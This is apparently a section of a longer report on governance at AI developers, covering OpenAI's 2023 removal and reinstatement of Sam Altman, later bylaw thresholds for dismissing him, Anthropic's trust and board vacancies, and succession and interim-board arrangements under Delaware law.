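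The main objection is that struggling companies may be more likely to adopt classified boards because they fear a takeover. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, therefore tracked firm value as companies adopted or dropped classified boards, using data from 1978 onward. They found no evidence that adopting one reduced value. Adoption was associated with higher value among companies that innovated a lot or depended heavily on relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. They argue that secure directors can make long-term commitments that investors seeking a quick sale might otherwise break.

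Following the same companies over time accounts for permanent differences between them, but companies still choose when to change their boards and may do so when they expect their prospects to change. Two court rulings in 2010 came closer to an experiment. In a dispute over Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, a Delaware court made it easier for a bidder to defeat a classified board, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision weeks later. Cohen and Wang (*How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, 2013) compared share prices around the two rulings and concluded that classified boards reduce value. Amihud and Stoyanov (*Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?*, 2017) found that the result was no longer statistically significant when they excluded very small companies and those with very low share prices.

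The finding about innovative companies is the most relevant to AI developers, which spend heavily on research and depend on scarce staff and large partners. But all five studies deal with takeovers or market value. A board could raise the share price by releasing a dangerous model early, or lower it by preventing an accident that nobody would have expected. The research is useful mainly because it weakens the claim that protected directors must be expensive for investors.

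### Answerable directors and secure directors

Removal without cause is easiest to justify when directors have stopped doing their job. A director who ignores warnings about escaping agents, or takes a job with a major supplier, may never do anything serious enough to be removed for cause. If the appointing body had to prove misconduct, it could spend months in court while the company kept testing models. Removal without cause also gives directors a reason to explain themselves to the appointing body before a dispute becomes serious.

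Protected tenure is more valuable when the body that appoints directors is itself under pressure. Investors, staff or a government might persuade it that a cautious director is costing the company too much. If it can remove that director at short notice, the director may give way before anyone openly threatens removal. Directors who know they have two more years can vote for a delay and see whether the evidence supports their decision.

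Tenure protects directors only against formal removal. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 resigned under pressure from investors and employees who had no power to remove them, and a three-year term would not have relieved that pressure.

The best compromise is probably to protect only some directors from immediate removal. The appointing body could still remove most directors immediately, but would have to publish its reasons and give 30 days' notice before removing a member of the safety committee. The member would keep voting during that time, and an attorney general or outside evaluators could examine the reasons. If the member had committed fraud or leaked secrets, the body could immediately suspend their access to sensitive information. The delay would also keep incompetent members on the committee longer. It would matter most when a majority wanted to remove someone just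 before a release, because the committee could still vote to halt the release before its membership changed.

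## Removing and replacing the chief executive

Directors influence how a developer builds and releases models mainly by choosing its chief executive. OpenAI judges dangerous models under a procedure called the Preparedness Framework. Stokel-Walker notes that an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later.

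### What the directors knew

The board had six members at the time. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, according to Fortune (2023). Two more outsiders had resigned in March and July, which left the board evenly split between executives and outsiders, according to a Wired report reposted by AIPressRoom. Sutskever joined the three remaining outsiders. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, they could not have acted without one of the executives, because a removal without notice needed four members.

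Several of the people involved later explained their reasons under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to for-profit, which a jury decided in OpenAI's favour on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner told the jury that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, an example of what she called a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley said in recorded testimony that she voted to remove Altman because his deceptions had produced a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*,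 2026).

Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the dismissal, and Musk's side wanted the jury to hear that Altman was dishonest, so their testimony should be treated with caution. But Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, campaigned for Altman's return, and she too testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Her testimony makes the central complaint much harder to dismiss.

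McCauley also connected the complaint to safety, testifying that directors increasingly doubted whether they were really overseeing the for-profit company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On this account, the directors believed that they could not trust what they heard about the models, not that any particular model was dangerous.

### From 17 to 22 November 2023

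At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with Sutskever and the three outside directors. Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and read out the announcement. According to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*, a Vietnamese account of the day, the directors urged Altman to support Murati as interim chief executive, and he promised to do so. Brockman joined a separate call at 12:23 and learned that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president. OpenAI published the news almost immediately. The only reason the board gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned the same day.

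At 11:44, sixteen minutes before Altman's call, Murati texted Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of OpenAI's largest partner, Microsoft. She asked for five minutes on something "extremely urgent and important". Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces the message, which was a trial exhibit.

Over the weekend, a memo to staff ruled out "malfeasance" and blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. Fortune (2023), citing The Information, reported that the investment firms Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital negotiated privately for Altman's return. Altman claimed in a text that the directors had asked him on Saturday morning to come back.

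On Sunday D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on terms and asked for time until the end of the day. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused to wait and began preparing what Altman called "plan b". Shortly after seven that evening, Murati reported from a call with the board that things looked "directionally very bad". The directors had explained to her why Altman could not be chief executive. They wanted a successor in place that night, but not Murati, who had by then rehired Altman on her own authority. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit.

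Just before midnight, Murati agreed to Altman's proposal for a petition in which all the staff would threaten to quit and join a new venture. According to Good Morning America, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

In their petition, OpenAI employees demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. At 1:16 on Monday morning Murati texted Nadella, asking him to confirm a sentence for the petition that promised every OpenAI employee a job at Microsoft's new subsidiary with the same compensation. She added that the organisers were taking this out of the public document and would pass it on privately. Nadella confirmed the promise at 7:10. Nearly 500 people, including Sutskever, had signed by about then. When Fortune (2023) published its report that day, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed, or about 93 per cent.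 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the staff at about 770, which would make the share 91 per cent.

At 9:33 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, 21 November, Murati told Scott that the two sides had an agreement. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman had been out for about 105 hours, during which OpenAI had two interim chief executives for roughly two days each. Microsoft had no representative on the old board, but OpenAI announced that the new one would include a non-voting Microsoft observer.

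### The WilmerHale review

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. WilmerHale did not attribute it to concerns about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances or its statements to customers and business partners. It found that the directors had rushed the decision without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, the new chair, said WilmerHale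 had also found that the directors acted in good faith and did not anticipate some of the instability that followed.

Good Morning America reported the conclusion as a finding that the removal was unwarranted, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. A board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive even when their conduct does not require it, and most dismissals are of this kind. The summary also rejects safety as a motive, but this does not contradict McCauley's testimony that directors who could not trust their main source of information doubted their ability to oversee safety.

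The board that commissioned the investigation was formed as part of Altman's return, and OpenAI chose what to publish from it. The criticisms of procedure are still easy to accept because the texts and the timetable support them. The judgment that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is harder to assess without the evidence behind it.

At the trial, a witness blamed bad legal advice for the way the directors had acted. Governance specialists interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

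### Why the directors gave way

The directors reversed their decision although no vote forced them to. After Sutskever signed the petition, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining seats. Fortune pointed out that investors had no say in OpenAI's governance and so could not vote the directors out. On Sunday night the directors were apparently prepared to lose the staff, but by Tuesday night they had agreed to terms.

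One explanation is that the directors had no successor prepared. Sutskever had been worried about Altman for a year, yet Murati, the first interim chief executive, spent her two days in the post working for Altman's return, and the directors had to find her replacement over a weekend. They had even asked Altman to support her when they dismissed him. In testimony relayed by 凤凰网科技, Toner compared Murati to someone watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. A committed interim chief executive would not have helped to organise the petition, as Murati did, but Shear, whom the directors chose to replace her, could not stop it either.

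The evidence that staff received too little explanation is even clearer. They had one phrase in a public announcement and a memo that mostly described what Altman had not done. The directors could have said more, since they gave Murati a fuller explanation on Sunday night, but by then it was too late to win over anyone else. A fuller account probably would not have been enough, though. Murati had raised concerns about Altman's management with the board, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. She was still the first to sign the petition, and Sutskever, who knew the reasons as well as anybody, signed it too.

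In June 2026, Murati defended her actions by saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without them. But the main way it could have fallen apart was the mass resignation threatened in her petition.

Employees' shares also gave them a reason to want Altman back. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of a 2026 academic paper written by the paper's authors, describes employees paid in equity, along with founders and investors, as a constant source of pressure on people appointed to guard a mission. The only direct evidence in the texts that money mattered is that the organisers secured a promise of equal compensation from Microsoft before they asked people to threaten to leave. This shows that the organisers expected pay to matter to their colleagues, but not how many signed because of it.

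Microsoft's offer best fits the timing of the directors' reversal. They had withstood investors all weekend, but gave in within two days of an offer that let the whole staff leave together without losing pay. Altman told Murati that the new venture would have the computing power and the intellectual property. The directors therefore risked being left in charge of a company with almost nobody to carry out its mission. Without such an offer, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately, and many of their threats to resign would probably have been empty.

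Microsoft's ability to hire everyone seems to have been necessary for the reversal, and the board's poor preparation made the staff willing to go. If the board had had a trusted successor and a convincing explanation, fewer people would have wanted to accept Microsoft's offer, and it might have failed.

### The two-thirds rule

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made its chief executive harder to dismiss. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, analysed the new bylaws as an expert witness hired by Musk's lawyers. According to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a summary of his analysis in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, OpenAI Group can now dismiss its chief executive only if two thirds of its non-employee directors agree. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

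If the Group still has nine directors, eight can vote, since Altman cannot. A dismissal needs two thirds of the eight, which rounds up to six votes, so any three can block it.

| Board and rule | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Other directors he needs on his side |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, majority of six directors | 4 | 2 |
| May 2026, two thirds of six non-employee directors | 4 | 3 |
| Now, two thirds of eight non-employee directors | 6 | 3 |
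| Now, if a majority of all nine directors were enough | 5 | 4 |

The newsletter gives a different figure for May 2026, when the board had only seven directors. It reports that Altman needed just two directors besides himself to block his removal. That would be correct if he could vote and the rule required two thirds of all seven directors, which is five. If only non-employees count, as the newsletter describes the rule, he needed three. With nine directors, he needs three colleagues on either reading, because both require six votes to remove him.

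The rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023. All three non-employee directors wanted to remove him, and two votes would have been enough. They would not have needed Sutskever's vote, and Brockman's would not have counted. Excluding employees from the vote makes it easier to dismiss a chief executive whose subordinates sit on the board. When almost all the directors are outsiders, as they are now, the higher threshold makes dismissal harder.

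The best argument for a high threshold is the damage a mistaken dismissal can do. The paper summarised by EIN Presswire describes the 2023 dismissal as nearly wiping out the for-profit company and its investors, and argues that unaccountable guardians can achieve the opposite of what they intended. A board that needs six of eight votes must persuade sceptics before it acts, which might expose a weak case or the lack of a successor. But the directors of 2023 failed mainly in how they prepared and explained their decision. Six directors can be as hasty as four, and a rule requiring an inquiry and a named successor would more directly address the failures WilmerHale identified.

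The argument against requiring a supermajority to remove the chief executive is that five of eight independent directors could lose confidence in him and still have to work with him and rely on him for information about the models they supervise. Three loyal directors could block his removal, and that is not many to find over several years, particularly if he has any influence over who joins the board.

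According to the newsletter, supermajority rules are becoming rare, and the proxy adviser ISS found that just over a third of S&P 500 companies used them in 2024. The comparison with OpenAI is loose because such rules usually govern stockholders' votes on mergers and charter changes, while OpenAI's governs its directors' power over an executive.

### Whether the Foundation can get round the threshold

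The OpenAI Foundation can change who votes on dismissing Altman by replacing OpenAI Group's directors. Dismissing him requires the votes of six of the eight non-employee directors. If only five are in favor, the Foundation can replace one of the three opponents with a supporter, and the next vote can pass by six to two. If only four are in favor, it would have to replace two opponents.

The Foundation's board would first have to agree. Its eleven directors are Altman, the eight non-employee directors of the Group, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have no vote at the Group. If a simple majority is enough, six directors can act. How much easier this makes a dismissal depends on how Kolter and Christiano vote.

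| Support from Kolter and Christiano | Group directors who must also agree | Opponents the Foundation must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| One of them | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 6 of 8 | None, since six can already dismiss him |

The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano, could therefore lower the real threshold from six Group directors to four, which gives the rule against complete overlap between the boards practical importance. This advantage disappears if the Foundation needs two thirds of its own board, or eight votes, to remove a Group director, because six of those votes would still have to come from Group directors.

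Changing the bylaw might be simpler. Section 109 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets stockholders amend bylaws and allows a charter to give directors the same power. If OpenAI Group's charter does so and nothing else protects the two-thirds threshold, five of nine directors could repeal it and then dismiss Altman by an ordinary majority. A careful drafter would have prevented this by requiring two thirds for the amendment too. OpenAI has not published the bylaws, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did this.

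The law also requires replacement directors to exercise independent judgment. The Foundation could choose people who already shared its concerns, but a director who promised a vote in exchange for a seat would violate that requirement, and Altman's lawyers would look for such a promise. If the Foundation had to call a meeting to replace directors, Altman would have two days to rally staff and partners.

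Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described a repeat of November 2023 as possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because Altman now had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Christiano joined after the article was published. But the plan still needs at least four Group directors to turn against both Altman and some of their colleagues, and a group that large could probably win the remaining votes by persuasion.

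### Anthropic's trust and Dario Amodei

Anthropic's trust can dismiss Dario Amodei only through the board, as NDTV Profit explains. If Anthropic's bylaws set no higher threshold, the trust's four directors would have enough votes to dismiss him on a full board. But if the seventh director supported Amodei, the trustees could reportedly replace that director only with the consent of a committee that includes Amodei's sister Daniela.

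If the seventh seat were empty, Amodei and the other two directors from the general stockholder vote could block his dismissal with a three-to-three tie. If he stayed out of the vote because of his personal interest, the trust's three directors would win three to two. The older charter's tie-break would not help him, because a chief executive with a conflict of interest could not use it.

Dismissing Dario Amodei from Anthropic would involve the same practical difficulties as the dismissal at OpenAI, and some would be greater. The obvious interim chief executive is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The other five co-founders might object. Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google have their own AI businesses, and either could offer jobs to a large part of the staff. The trustees could have a lawful majority for dismissing him and still fail to remove him, unless they had arranged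 beforehand for someone to take over immediately.

### What an emergency succession plan contains

An emergency succession plan sets out who runs a company if its chief executive suddenly dies, falls ill, resigns or loses the job. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have policies on emergency succession. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has no equivalent rule.

An emergency succession plan lets directors prepare in secret to dismiss a chief executive, even though the chief executive normally helps to write it. Most of the arrangements are the same as those needed if the chief executive were in a car accident, and an annual review of them alarms nobody. If directors suddenly started looking for an interim chief executive, they would reveal what they had in mind.

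| What the plan settles | What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Who takes over on the first day, and who steps in if that person refuses or leaves; all have agreed beforehand | Murati took over, then worked for Altman's return |
| Which decisions the interim chief executive cannot make alone | Murati rehired Altman while the directors were choosing someone else |
| Who informs staff, investors and partners, in what order and with what reasons | Staff received one phrase and a short memo |
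| How the company keeps key employees, including what happens to their shares | More than 700 employees threatened to leave |
| Who speaks to the largest partners, and what those partners have agreed to | Microsoft offered jobs to the entire staff |
| Who controls the bank accounts, computer systems and models | Altman found his laptop locked after the call |
| Who leads the search for a permanent successor, and by when | The directors chose Shear over a weekend |

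Choosing an interim chief executive is hard because the best-qualified people usually owe their careers to the person they would replace. It may be easier to get a commitment in advance from a director or a retired executive. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his* reported in April 2026 that some OpenAI shareholders had privately suggested Taylor as Altman's successor. Taylor knows the company and has run a large business, but he would be voting on the dismissal that gave him the job. If he abstained, six of the other seven non-employee directors would have to agree to the dismissal.

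An ordinary handover can be quick. 中国企业家杂志 reports that when Jensen Huang resigned from the chip maker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, the company named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive in the same announcement, and the board began looking for a successor inside and outside the company. A resignation is easier to manage than a dismissal because the departing chief executive is not competing for the staff's loyalty.

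An AI developer's plan for replacing its chief executive has to cover its partners, which most companies could neglect. A developer could ask its main supplier of computing power to promise not to recruit its staff in large numbers for, say, 90 days after a change of chief executive. Antitrust law restricts such agreements between companies, so the promise would have to be narrow and closely tied to the partnership. Employees could still resign, but they could no longer count on moving to the supplier together. Retention payments and a guarantee that planned share sales will go ahead would give them another reason to wait for an explanation.

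At an AI developer, the plan also has to cover who decides on releases. On the first day, an interim chief executive at OpenAI would presumably inherit Altman's authority to approve models, perhaps with a launch already scheduled and without having seen the test results. The plan could suspend new releases for two weeks and require the Safety and Security Committee's written approval for any exception. Engineers would still need permission to ship urgent security fixes during that time, and the plan should name who can give it.

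## Filling vacant seats and appointing an interim board

A director's resignation can change who has a majority on the board, even if nobody amends a rule, because a vacant seat has no vote. In a crisis, a company may also need to replace most of its directors at once with interim directors who serve only until it finds a permanent board. Delaware law has default rules for both situations, and a company can change many of them in its charter or bylaws.

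### Who fills an empty seat

Under section 223 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a majority of the directors still in office can fill a vacant seat, and a sole remaining director can do so alone, according to Delaware Code's *Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012). The same rule covers seats that a company creates by enlarging its board. Counsel Stack, a legal database, carried the same wording in August 2026.

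By default, only the directors elected by a class of shares can fill that class's vacant seats, again by majority. At Anthropic, this would let any two of Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan choose a fourth Class T director, while Dario Amodei would have no say. Stockholders can normally fill seats between annual meetings too, as the Court of Chancery recognised in *Campbell v. Loew's*, so the trust could also elect someone directly with its Class T share. The nominating committee's reported right to refuse the trust's fourth director would probably apply either way.

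All of OpenAI Group's directors hold seats that belong to the Foundation's Class N stock, so the default rule would let the remaining directors fill a vacancy. The memorandum with California gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, which should rule this out if the Group's charter follows the memorandum closely. At the Foundation, the remaining directors fill vacancies, acting as "members" under the 2016 bylaws that OpenAI filed with the state.

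On a board elected every year, a replacement serves until the next annual election. On a classified board, the replacement serves until the departed director's group comes up for election, which can be almost three years away. Filling a seat just after an election therefore gives the people who choose the replacement much more influence than filling it just before one.

### A board below quorum

A quorum is normally a majority of all the seats, including the empty ones. The table applies the defaults to a board of seven.

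| Directors in office | What they can do | When a court can order an election |
|---|---|---|
| Five to seven | Any business, if four attend | If the company fails to hold its annual meeting |
| Four | Any business, but only if all four attend | The same |
| One to three | Fill the empty seats, but no other business | If holders of 10 per cent of the relevant voting stock ask |
| None | Nothing | If any officer or stockholder asks |

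If a quorum is four directors, a board with only four left cannot make a decision when any one of them stays away. A board with three cannot approve a contract or halt a release until it appoints more directors, but it can appoint four in an afternoon.

George Farley ignored this limit at Applied Energetics, a laser developer. As its sole remaining director, he issued himself 25 million shares. In 2020 the Court of Chancery held that he had no power to do so, because the board needed at least two directors for a quorum. He could lawfully have appointed another director before issuing the shares.

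The power to fill seats without a quorum could let one or two people choose an entire board. As a check, holders of at least 10 per cent of the voting stock can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election when the directors in office are less than a majority of the whole board, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Under the Delaware Code, the court can use that election to replace directors whom the remaining members have just chosen.

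This protection would do little for Anthropic's public stockholders. Only the trust can vote for Class T directors, so only the trust could ask for an election to those seats. For the three general seats, Founder LLC would qualify with its single share. If the court measured the 10 per cent in votes, other holders would need about 1.5 billion Class A shares, a fifth of the total, worth about $168 billion at the opening price of $111.50.

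If all nine directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards resigned from both, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would be the only directors left at the Foundation. Under the default rule, the two could fill the Foundation's nine empty seats, and the new board could use the Class N stock to appoint every director of OpenAI Group. The 2016 bylaws would let them act even faster, because the quorum under those bylaws depends on the number of directors in office, not the number of seats. But Kolter and Christiano would have to agree, since one vote is not a majority of two.

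### Deadlock and custodians

Even a board with a quorum can't act if it splits evenly. Section 226 lets a stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes over some or all of the board's powers. The stockholder must show that the directors are too divided to reach the required vote, that the deadlock threatens the business with irreparable injury, and that the stockholders can't end it. The court can also appoint a custodian when stockholders are too divided to elect successors to directors whose terms have expired. A custodian normally has to keep the business running rather than wind it up.

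A court may go as far as ordering the sale of a profitable company. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, the two co-founders of the translation company TransPerfect, were its only directors, and each side held half the stock. In 2015 Delaware's Court of Chancery appointed a custodian to sell the company over Shawe's objection. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017, and Shawe bought the company the following year. A developer that needed a decision about a model within days could not wait for such a process.

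A three-to-three split on Anthropic's board would probably not justify appointing a custodian if the trust could end it by filling the seventh seat. The case for a custodian would be stronger if the nominating committee kept refusing the trust's candidates, because neither side could then break the deadlock alone.

The requirement of injury to the business also favours complaints about commercial harm over complaints about safety. A tied vote that stopped Anthropic from paying for computing power would plainly hurt the company, but if a tie let a dangerous release go ahead, most of the harm might fall on outsiders while revenue rose. The trust could argue that a PBC's business includes its public benefit, but it would be asking the court to extend a remedy designed for companies that can no longer function.

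### When no directors remain

If every director has gone, any officer or stockholder can call a stockholders' meeting or ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. An officer can do this without owning shares, so even a chief executive whom the departed board had wanted to dismiss could start the process. The court can order the election but does not choose the winners. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation would be the only voter. At Anthropic, the trust would fill its own seats and stockholders would fill the others in a general vote.

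The Foundation has no stockholders, and under its 2016 bylaws, people stop being members as soon as they stop being directors. If all the directors left at once, nobody could elect a new board. A court would have to resolve this, probably by appointing directors or a custodian at an attorney general's request. The Foundation could prevent this by requiring the last directors to appoint successors before they leave.

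### Anthropic's empty seat in 2026

The first director Anthropic's trust elected was Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data-software company Confluent. Anthropic expected his experience building technology companies to help it grow. He left the board on 22 May 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust. Loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

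Kreps's departure on 22 May left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The trust's directors had been a majority for 38 days, since Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April. On 7 October, loops still listed Kreps's seat as vacant, and Financial Express named the same six directors in early November. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor before its shares began trading on 19 November, about six months after he left.

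Before Kreps resigned, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. While the trust left the seat empty, each group had three directors, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, a tie-breaking vote. If the groups disagreed, his side would win four to three.

During the vacancy, Anthropic was preparing the founders' Class F share. Amodei could not break a tied board vote when he had a conflict of interest, and he would probably have had one over this share. In that case, the trust's three directors could have blocked it with a tied vote. There is no public evidence that they tried to, or that the board tied on any vote during these months.

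The new charter Anthropic planned for its offering may have dropped the tie-break. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describe the special votes of the trust and the founders but no extra vote for the chief executive. This is weak evidence that the company removed the tie-break, since a short description could easily omit it. Without the tie-break, the trust's three directors would tie such votes instead of losing them, but the trust would still have less power than with a full board.

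The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time. Few people are both qualified to oversee a frontier AI developer and free of ties to its suppliers, customers and competitors. The trust itself had only three trustees after Kreps left, by Kingston's count. A fourth, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Candidates may also have wanted to see the terms of the new charter before agreeing to serve.

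But this was the trust's second long delay in filling the same seat. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps's election until May 2024. Together, the two delays lasted about a year, so the trust had no director in that seat for roughly a third of the time between the planned date and early October 2026.

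### Who gains from waiting

A group that benefits from a vacancy can prolong it by delaying, without rejecting any candidate. If Anthropic's nominating committee can withhold consent to the seventh director, for example, it could ask for another interview, a fuller check of the candidate's investments or a wider choice of names. Each request might be reasonable, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the committee was being careful or wanted the seat to stay empty.

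Vacancies also change the number of votes that a fraction represents. Under OpenAI Group's reported two-thirds rule, if five of the eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Sam Altman, they are one vote short. If one of his three supporters resigns and the Foundation leaves the seat empty, two thirds of seven rounds up to five, and the same five directors can dismiss him. If the Foundation fills the seat with another supporter of Altman, they fail again. (This assumes that the rule counts only directors in office.)

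Loops describes a similar rule in earlier versions of Anthropic's charter. For certain matters, the company needed the approval of either the director elected by its preferred investors or 61 per cent of the board. The 61 per cent threshold meant five votes with seven directors in office and four with six.

OpenAI's board had six members when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Three outside directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them. The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were a majority of six but would not have been a majority of nine. The vacancies therefore allowed a smaller group to make the decision, although the three who had left might have agreed with it.

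A charter can reduce the advantage of leaving a seat empty by giving some directors more votes than others, which section 141(d) of the Delaware statute allows. Anthropic's charter could always give the Class T directors four votes in total. If only three were in office, each would cast one and a third votes, and together they could still outvote the other three directors, so the founders would gain nothing from delay. But the trustees would have less reason to fill the seat quickly, and until they did, the board would have one fewer person to notice a mistake.

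### Four ways to appoint an interim board

Under Delaware law, interim directors have the same powers as permanent directors from their first day, unless the charter limits those powers. The people who choose an interim board are therefore giving it control of the company.

| Who appoints | What starts the process | Likely time | Who controls the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing directors | Their resignations, with a later effective date | Hours, if they agree on names | A majority of the board, including those leaving |
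| The appointing body | A vacancy, or its own decision to remove directors | Hours to days, with candidates ready | The Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees |
| A list named in advance | An event that the charter or bylaws define | Immediate, if those listed will serve | Whoever wrote the list |
| A court | A request from someone entitled to make one | Weeks for an election, often longer for a custodian | The voters in an election, or the judge who appoints a custodian |

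Under section 223(d), a director who resigns as of a future date can vote on who fills the seat, and the new director takes over on that date. An entire board can therefore choose its successors and leave together. This is useful when directors have lost the staff's trust but still want competent successors. It also lets them install friends, or offer seats to whoever is pressing them to go. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 agreed on a new board while negotiating his return, when they had little bargaining power left.

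If a board always chooses its own successors, its outlook can last for decades. The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's kept an independent, self-selecting board after Unilever bought it. Fortune reports that the board's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory led American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings. It quotes a critic, Fried, who calls the arrangement "ill-considered" because the directors could harm Unilever and were hard to remove. Supporters of a mission might consider this independence the arrangement's main strength. A self-selecting interim board at an AI developer would be equally hard to remove whether it was careful or reckless.

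The most natural way to fill seats that the Foundation or the trust controls is to let that body appoint the replacements, because the charter already gives it that power. At OpenAI, however, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board that might need replacing, so if they caused the crisis, they would be choosing the people sent to fix it. Anthropic's trustees have no seats on the company's board, but they can fill only three of its seven seats without anyone's consent, so they could not install a complete interim board alone. Either body could also call its appointees "interim" to discourage objections and then leave them in place.

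A list of replacement directors named in advance can be used quickly, and it lets people choose candidates before they know which side those candidates will help. Section 110 of Delaware's corporation law lets a board approve a list of people who will count as directors if an attack, an epidemic or a similar catastrophe prevents a quorum from meeting. A quarrel over the chief executive would not qualify, so a developer would need its own rule in the charter or bylaws. The trust could instead sign a written consent that appoints replacements if its directors resign, but under section 228 such a consent must take effect within 60 days, so the trustees would have to renew it about every two months.

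Candidates on a list of replacement directors can become unsuitable, for example by taking a job with a supplier, so somebody must check the list regularly. A chief executive who helps to write the list may favour friends. And if the list takes effect whenever most of the board resigns, directors who like the candidates could resign together to bring them in.

A court is the most independent of the four, but it can act only if someone sues. It is also slow, and its proceedings could make a private safety dispute public before the company has fixed the danger. A judge who appoints a custodian can look beyond the candidates that the two sides propose, but few experienced custodians will know how to assess an AI model. One side could also refuse every compromise, hoping that a custodian would be easier to work with than the other side's directors. Courts are therefore better suited to deciding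 who may appoint directors than to supplying directors quickly.

For the trust's seats at Anthropic, appointment by the trustees would work best with a reserve list. The trustees would search for a permanent director as they do now, but if a seat stayed empty for 60 days, the first available person on a list they had approved that year would take it. The nominating committee would have to give any consent it was entitled to give when the trustees wrote the list, before a particular vote was at stake. Under this rule, someone would have filled Kreps's seat from 21 July 2026, and the trustees could have replaced that person after finishing their search.

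## How quickly interim boards are replaced and to whom they answer

The agreement that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023 put three directors in charge of the company. OpenAI announced no date for them to leave, and two of the three were still directors in mid-2026. Other companies and nonprofits have replaced interim directors within weeks, or kept them for years after the directors had promised to leave.

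### OpenAI's initial board

On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Sam Altman to return as chief executive with a "new initial board" of three, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and Adam D'Angelo stayed on from the old board. Fortune (2023) dates Altman's official reinstatement to 29 November.

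Altman told staff that the three directors would enlarge the board, improve the company's governance and oversee an independent review of recent events. In the messages that OpenAI published, neither he nor Taylor mentioned an end date or any limit on what the three could decide. Calling the board "initial" implied that it would grow, but all of its first members could stay on.

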